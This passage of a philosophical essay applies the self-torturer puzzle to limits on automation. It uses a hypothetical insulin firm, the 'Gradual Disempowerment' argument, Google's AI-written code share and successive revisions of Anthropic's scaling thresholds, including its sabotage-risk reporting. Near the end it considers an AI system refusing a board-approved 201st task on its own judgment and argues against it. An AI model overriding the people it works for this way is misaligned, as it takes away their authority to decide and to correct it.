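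The experimenters also attached penalties to the deadlines. The self-torturer faces no penalty for passing his chosen stopping point, and he gets $10,000 for each step past it. But his task is easier because he only has to leave the dial alone, while the students had to find time for tedious work. The deadline studies suggest that people like setting limits more than they benefit from them, but the studies don't show how often someone would stick to a limit he could keep by doing nothing.

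### Does it help to see a choice as one of a series?

In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, the less conscientious students put off the work when they had one list to do, but not when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman think facing a repeated task helped these students control themselves. This is possible, but the students with three lists also had more work to fit into each week, so they had less spare time in which to delay.

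George Ainslie's theory of self-control predicts that seeing choices as a series will help, because people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose a woman divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of weeks she must wait for it. She then values a reward of 10 now at 10 and a reward of 18 next week at only 9, so she takes the smaller reward. The table shows how she would see the same choice now if she faced it every week for five weeks.

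| When the smaller reward would come | Smaller reward (10) | Larger reward (18), a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| In 1 week | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| In 2 weeks | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| In 3 weeks | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| In 4 weeks | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 22.8 | 26.1 |

A person who decides only about this week will take the smaller, earlier reward, but a person who must decide for all five weeks at once will wait for the larger ones. In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this prediction with students, using money in one experiment and pizza in another. The students chose the larger, later reward more often when they had to decide for five weeks at once. They were moderately patient when they chose each week separately but were told that their current choice might indicate how they would choose later. Ainslie and John Monterosso also found that rats waited more often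 for a larger amount of sugar water when each choice determined several rewards in a row. The rats presumably made no resolutions, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a fear of breaking one.

The self-torturer is most like the students who chose each week separately, because at 300 he can't settle all his later choices. But a student got a larger reward each time she waited, whereas the self-torturer gets nothing noticeable from a single refusal and benefits only if he refuses often enough. The experiments also don't test whether people can choose a sensible place to stop when taking every reward and refusing every reward would both be mistakes.

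Thinking about later choices can also make people less careful. Some psychologists have argued that a person who sees today's breakfast as one of several may eat a pastry now because she expects to eat healthily tomorrow. Ainslie's method works when she takes today's choice as a sign of what she will do tomorrow, but it fails if she uses tomorrow's good behaviour to excuse today's choice. The self-torturer has this excuse every week, and on Tenenbaum and Raffman's account it is a good one nearly every time.

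### What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins?

The acceptable range has blurred edges, and there is some evidence that people behave worse when they don't know exactly where a limit is. *The Timing of Suboptimality* reports experiments in which people divided their time between a task with immediate rewards and one with delayed rewards. They did almost as well as possible when they knew the deadline, but when it was uncertain, they spent too long on the immediate rewards and then tried to catch up too late.

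Groups have a further problem, because each member can leave the effort to others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups play a game in which everyone would lose money if they together contributed less than a certain amount. People were almost certain to cooperate when they knew the amount, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when the amount was uncertain.

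A simpler game shows why. Ten people have tokens worth $1 each, and everyone loses $20 unless they give up at least 100 tokens between them. If the others have given 90, the last person should give 10, since this costs her $10 and saves her $20. But if the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 51 to 150, each extra token in that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. This is worth 20 cents to the person who gives it and $2 to the group as a whole. Each person is therefore better off keeping the dollar, and if everyone does, they all lose $20.

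Cooperation also depends on how uncertain the threshold is. If the threshold could be only one of five numbers, a token could reduce the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, which would be worth $4 to the person who gave it. In this game, cooperation becomes hard to sustain once there are more than 20 possible thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line and tested it in the laboratory, with results that broadly supported the prediction. Narrowing the uncertainty may therefore help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* considers whether signs that a threshold is near could do this.

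A group could also pick a number and treat it as the limit. Governments have done something like this with global warming, which they have agreed to keep well below 2°C and ideally to 1.5°C. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) attributes the use of two targets to deep uncertainty about where the danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players could propose a total for the group and pledge their own contributions before giving anything. They mostly did as they had said when they knew the threshold, but when they didn't know it, they pledged less than their proposals required and then gave even less.

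This is discouraging evidence about limits that nobody enforces, but it applies less directly to a person acting alone. If one person in the simpler game had to bear the group's whole loss of $200, each token in the uncertain range would cost her $1 and save her $2 on average, so she would have good reason to keep giving. The self-torturer also bears all of his own pain. The game has an exact threshold, even when the players can't know it. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the self-torturer's range has none, and these experiments don't test how people behave in that case.

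## Can a limit on automation be justified in this way, and would it last?

Suppose a company makes insulin. Its staff do 500 tasks, such as ordering supplies, paying invoices, scheduling repairs and testing batches for contamination. Each week the company may hand one task to an AI system, and each task it hands over will save it $40,000 a year. If it hands over all 500, it will save $20 million a year.

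The company also wants to remain able to run its factory and correct mistakes, including any that the AI systems make. A single transfer hardly affects this. If an AI system takes over the repair schedule, the engineers still know the machines and could draw up a schedule themselves. But after 500 transfers, there may be nobody left who understands how the factory works, and training new people could take years. Assume that anywhere from about 150 to 250 transfers would save the company enough money and leave it enough control, though this range, like the one on the dial, has no exact boundaries.

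### Is the company in the self-torturer's position?

Tenenbaum and Raffman's account applies here if refusing a transfer is a general means to staying in control, which requires meeting their four conditions. Most transfers seem to meet them. The company will have hundreds of opportunities to refuse, it will lose control if it never refuses, no single refusal determines whether it stays in control, and the managers know all this.

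The second condition may not hold. An airline can let autopilots do most of the flying and still have its pilots practise landing by hand. The insulin company could likewise stay in control without refusing any transfers if it kept a crew who regularly ran the factory without AI. But the crew's practice costs money too, and skipping one session never makes a noticeable difference, so the company would face the same problem with practice sessions.

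The third condition clearly fails for some tasks. Perhaps only one engineer knows how to restart the filling line after a power cut. If the company gives her job to an AI system and she leaves, nobody can restart the line when that system fails. The company must refuse this transfer to stay in control, so it has a reason to refuse this one in particular. If five engineers know how to restart the line, the company can do without any one of them, but it must keep the last, just as the man who wants milk must stop at the last store.

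Other transfers are dangerous because of their effect on later ones. The company might put an AI system in charge of deciding which tasks to transfer, or give it sole control of passwords that the staff would need to take the tasks back. After that, the company may not get another chance to refuse, so refusing these transfers is not arbitrary either.

A company should therefore look for tasks like these before it picks a number. It can also choose the order, handing over the invoices long before the contamination tests. The choice is arbitrary only among the many ordinary tasks that save about the same amount and matter about equally.

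The fourth condition often fails in large organisations. If each department decides about its own tasks, the head of purchasing may know about two transfers in her department but not about the 240 that other departments have made. Like the amnesiac self-torturer, she can't see that refusing would protect anything. The company could lose control of its factory even though no manager made an irrational decision. To prevent this, somebody has to count all the transfers and tell the people who approve them.

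### May the board refuse a harmless transfer?

Suppose the count has reached 200, and the finance director proposes handing over the ordering of cardboard boxes. She points out that this would save $40,000 a year and that no test could detect any effect on the company's control of its factory.

On the vague-goal account, the board may refuse without disputing any of this. A company that approves every proposal with a clear benefit and no measurable harm will approve all 500, so the board has to turn down some harmless transfers to stay in control, and this can be one of them. It must stop somewhere even if nobody ever finds a harmful transfer. But it may equally well approve the boxes and stop at 201, so a director can't use Tenenbaum and Raffman's account to prove that 200 is the limit.

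The permission also has limits, as with the writer and the burning building. If the 201st transfer would bring in a system that finds contaminated batches the staff miss, and so save patients' lives, the board can't refuse it just because it has to refuse some transfers. White's complaint that the account doesn't make clear where the permission ends applies here too, since many transfers will be worth much more than $40,000 and much less than a life.

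Someone who thinks that control comes in degrees, as Chappell thinks pain does, can reach a similar answer by arithmetic. Suppose the company would give up $30 million a year rather than lose control completely. The 500 transfers cost it an average of $60,000 each in lost control, and each saves only $40,000. The early ones probably cost less than the average, so some are still worth making. But if a test finds no loss of control from any of them, the test isn't sensitive enough. The board can therefore reject the finance director's argument without first deciding whether its goal is vague or graded.

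### Could a whole society hand over too much?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government through many small shifts, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They think these institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because the institutions can't function without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it can't neglect its citizens entirely. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to live on taxes from AI companies.

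As with the dial, people and institutions bring about the result simply by following their own immediate incentives. However, the self-torturer can refuse at 900 as easily as at 100. Kulveit and colleagues think refusal gets harder as automation proceeds, because companies that profit from it can use their wealth to influence public opinion and the law, while people who have lost their jobs have less power to resist.

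They also describe a loss of control that comes before any transfer. Once firms expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train people to do it. The insulin company might stop hiring young engineers years before it hands over the engineers' tasks, and anyone counting transfers would then underestimate how much control it had lost.

A society also consists of many agents with different goals. The insulin company wants to control its own factory, but it may have no goal of preserving humanity's influence, and its refusals would hardly affect that influence. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account can explain why a government with this goal must stop somewhere, but not why each firm should make its small contribution. The firms' problem is closer to that of the groups who had to give up tokens to prevent a shared loss.

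Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios like this one leave out too much of social life. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people form movements, pass laws and fight over new technology. They also act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly set off serious social conflict before such AI exists, and that the trend towards automation could stall, split or reverse.

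This criticism isn't quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because those who resist the pressure to automate will eventually lose their place to those who don't. But Jedlička is right that this answer assumes a lot about who would win. Neither paper measures how strong the resistance would be.

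The timing of the resistance matters for stopping. A self-torturer at 600 has a very strong motive to refuse, but he is already far outside his acceptable range. People who resist only once they feel the loss of influence may be in the same position. Jedlička's point about expectations is more encouraging, because people who act on what they foresee can stop while they still have some influence.

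### Three pressures that the dial lacks

Suppose the board picks 200 as its limit. On the vague-goal account, that limit is stable only in the sense that nobody can show the board is irrational to keep it. The self-torturer can rely on this kind of stability fairly comfortably because he has only the doctor's phone calls to deal with, but a company has to deal with more.

A self-torturer who stops at 300 keeps his $3,000,000 whatever anyone else does, but an insulin company has rivals. If it stops at 200 transfers and a rival goes on to 400, the rival saves $8,000,000 a year more and can cut its prices. The lower end of the acceptable range depends on how much money the company needs to save, so it rises as rivals automate. The upper end stays where it is, because the staff still need to know just as much to run the factory. If the company soon needs at least 300 transfers to survive but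 can't stay in control beyond about 250, it has no acceptable stopping point left. Like Harry, who wanted as much money as possible and no pain at all, it has to give up or change one of its goals.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to face a disadvantage of this kind, perhaps a fatal one. How bad it is depends on the business. A company with sales of $2 billion a year can probably survive a disadvantage of $8 million, which is 0.4% of its sales, but a company with sales of $50 million probably can't, because the same amount is 16% of its sales.

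The self-torturer remembers what 0 was like, but companies also replace the people who make their decisions. A new chief executive who arrives at 200 transfers will tend to think of 200 as normal. If she adds 20, and each of her four successors adds 20 more, the company will reach 300 without any of them making a big change. White advised the self-torturer to compare his position with distant settings as well as with the next one, but a company may have nobody left who remembers the distant settings. The people best able to judge whether the factory could run without AI are the workers whose jobs the company has given to AI.

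The self-torturer feels his pain, but a company may not notice that it has lost control until something goes wrong. It could find out sooner by switching off the AI systems for a day and letting the staff run the factory, just as the self-torturer can try out settings each week before deciding.

The limit may still not last, because the company is free to revise its goal. Suppose it wants at first to be able to run the factory without AI. When it no longer can, it decides that it only needs to be able to check the AI systems' work, then that checking a sample is enough, and finally that being able to change supplier is enough. It can reach 500 transfers while achieving its stated goal at every stage. Tenenbaum's coward used the same loophole when she decided that she had never much wanted the Grail.

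Some revisions are sensible, since the company may learn that the AI systems make far fewer mistakes than it feared and that it needs less control than it thought. One way to tell a sensible revision from an excuse is to ask whether the company would have accepted the new standard before it had a transfer to approve. If the board decides that checking a sample is enough in the same week that it becomes unable to check more, it is probably making excuses.

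### Google's new code

In October 2024, Google said that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code, which its engineers then reviewed. The share later rose to 50%, and by April 2026 it was 75%.

Google's figures rise steadily, like a self-torturer's dial, but they are weak evidence that companies can't keep to limits, because Google never set one. They also don't show that Google is losing control of its software. The percentage rises when an engineer lets an AI system finish a line she has begun, which gives up very little control, and also when she lets it design a whole program, which gives up a lot. A more informative measure would be how long Google's engineers take to find a serious fault without AI, and whether that time is increasing.

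Judging from the figures, it seems that being round isn't enough to make a number work as a limit. Half is about as conspicuous a stopping point as there is between none and all, but nobody had treated it as a limit, so Google had no reason to stop there.

### How Anthropic revised its thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a better test, because the company did set limits and has published each revision with a list of changes. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models, and the policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Under an earlier version, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place. In 2024 Anthropic said it was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

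Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. It now distinguishes between precautions it plans to take whatever other companies do and those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it can't commit to taking the second group on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

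Anthropic's old commitment was to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, which is a reason to stop at that point and not later. Anthropic gave up the commitment anyway because of pressure from rivals. So a limit may not last even when there is a good reason for its exact position.

To judge whether the revision was justified, Quinn would ask whether anything unforeseen had happened since Anthropic adopted the policy in 2023. Competition between AI developers was already obvious then, so a critic can argue that nothing had. Anthropic could reply that it had always said it would revise the policy as it gained experience, and that it now had a better idea of how much the overall risk depends on other companies. But if a company can abandon a commitment because of pressures it knew about when it made it, other people have less reason to rely on that commitment.

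Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has developed, or is about to develop, what it calls a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its nearest competitor were six months behind, the delay might last about six months.

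The second is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic will then match those competitors' precautions, and delay if it must. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from this commitment. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five were would be about 59%.

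In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's terms, it remains permitted to stop at any time but is required to stop only in a few cases. A self-torturer who was permitted to stop, but never required to, could still go on to setting 1,000.

Any exact threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for automated AI research will be somewhat arbitrary, because AI can take over research gradually. Anthropic describes the changes to the policy in a list attached to version 3.4.

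| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | No separate threshold |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two thresholds: AI can fully automate entry-level AI research, or can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
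| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clarification that "progress" means overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

Version 1.0 did have a threshold for AI that could replicate and adapt on its own. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded this to a "checkpoint", which called for more testing but didn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it revised that threshold once it knew more. This is close to picking, because the company had good reason to draw a line but little reason to draw it exactly there.

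The change in February 2026 is harder to interpret. On February 10, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the 2025 threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect without that threshold. A suspicious reader may think Anthropic removed a limit just as it was about to reach it.

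This is partly right, but crossing the old threshold would not have required Anthropic to stop. Anthropic would have had to explain the main risks of a model pursuing goals it shouldn't have, and how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Version 3.0 also has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic therefore kept much of the work that the old threshold was meant to trigger, but outsiders lost a marker for judging how far automation had gone.

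The July 2026 version shows why a threshold's purpose matters. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. At double that speed, the increase in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). If the increase would have fallen to threefold without AI's help, and AI restored it to ninefold, AI research would depend heavily on AI, but its overall speed would be unchanged, so this wouldn't count as the required acceleration.

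Anthropic accepts this consequence. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold makes sense for that purpose, but it would not suit a company that wanted to remain able to run and correct its own research, because such a company could learn little from the speed of progress about what its staff can still do. The other way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace the entire research staff, which on the insulin company's scale comes near the 500th transfer. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

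### A line at zero

Governments have set at least one limit that does not require choosing among neighbouring points. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This differs from a limit of 200 transfers in several helpful ways. Like a drinker who gives up alcohol, the two governments can point to the boundary between none and some. They have a good reason to put the limit there, because one mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and no series of harmless steps has to come first. Because both sides accepted the same limit, neither has to fall behind by keeping to it, provided each trusts the other.

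But a joint statement doesn't give either government a way to check what the other is doing, and the line is only as clear as the idea of a human decision. An AI system could analyse the radar data, estimate the chance that an attack was real and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to say yes or no. A government could hand over these tasks one at a time while a human still gave the order. At some point the human would no longer have meaningful control, and it would be hard to say when. The line at zero settles who gives the order but leaves vague how much of the thinking that person must do.

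### Who should hold the limit?

The insulin company's board is the obvious candidate to set the limit, since it has the goal that makes refusing further transfers reasonable. But it also receives the savings from each transfer, and it can change any limit it sets. Anthropic has the same problem. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a separate trust, so the company can always loosen its own limits. It must publish each change and record how the new version differs from the last, which doesn't prevent revisions but makes a long series of small ones much easier for other people to notice.

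An outside body could apply the same limit to the company and its rivals, so that none of them would lose customers to the others by stopping. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably be best put into practice by third parties that oversee all the leading developers. A regulator would also have good reason to name an exact number, as lawmakers do when they set a speed limit.

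Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to get round a limit the more money it costs them, and countries that refuse to automate may fall behind those that do automate. But even a temporary limit could be worth having, because it would give companies time to find out how well their staff could still cope without AI.

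Whether an AI system may instead enforce the limit by declining more tasks depends on whose goal would justify the refusal. The goal of staying in control belongs to the company, whose board may permissibly go on to a 201st task. If an AI system declined that task because the company had to stop somewhere, it would be turning the board's permission to stop at 200 into a requirement. Similarly, a friend who thinks a writer should work more may tell her so, but her permission to put down her newspaper doesn't entitle him to take it away.

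The case is different if the AI system declines the task because the task would remove the last engineer who can restart the filling line. The system can then point to a specific harm that the board may have overlooked, and reporting this harm and letting the board decide would usually be enough.

The board could also instruct an AI system in advance to refuse everything after 200. The refusal would then serve the board's own plan, like a lock on the dial. If the board can cancel the instruction whenever it likes, the limit is no firmer than the board's resolve, although having to cancel it openly might make the directors reconsider. If the board can't cancel the instruction, it has handed over the decision about how much to automate, and a company that wants to correct its own mistakes has an especially clear reason not to do that.
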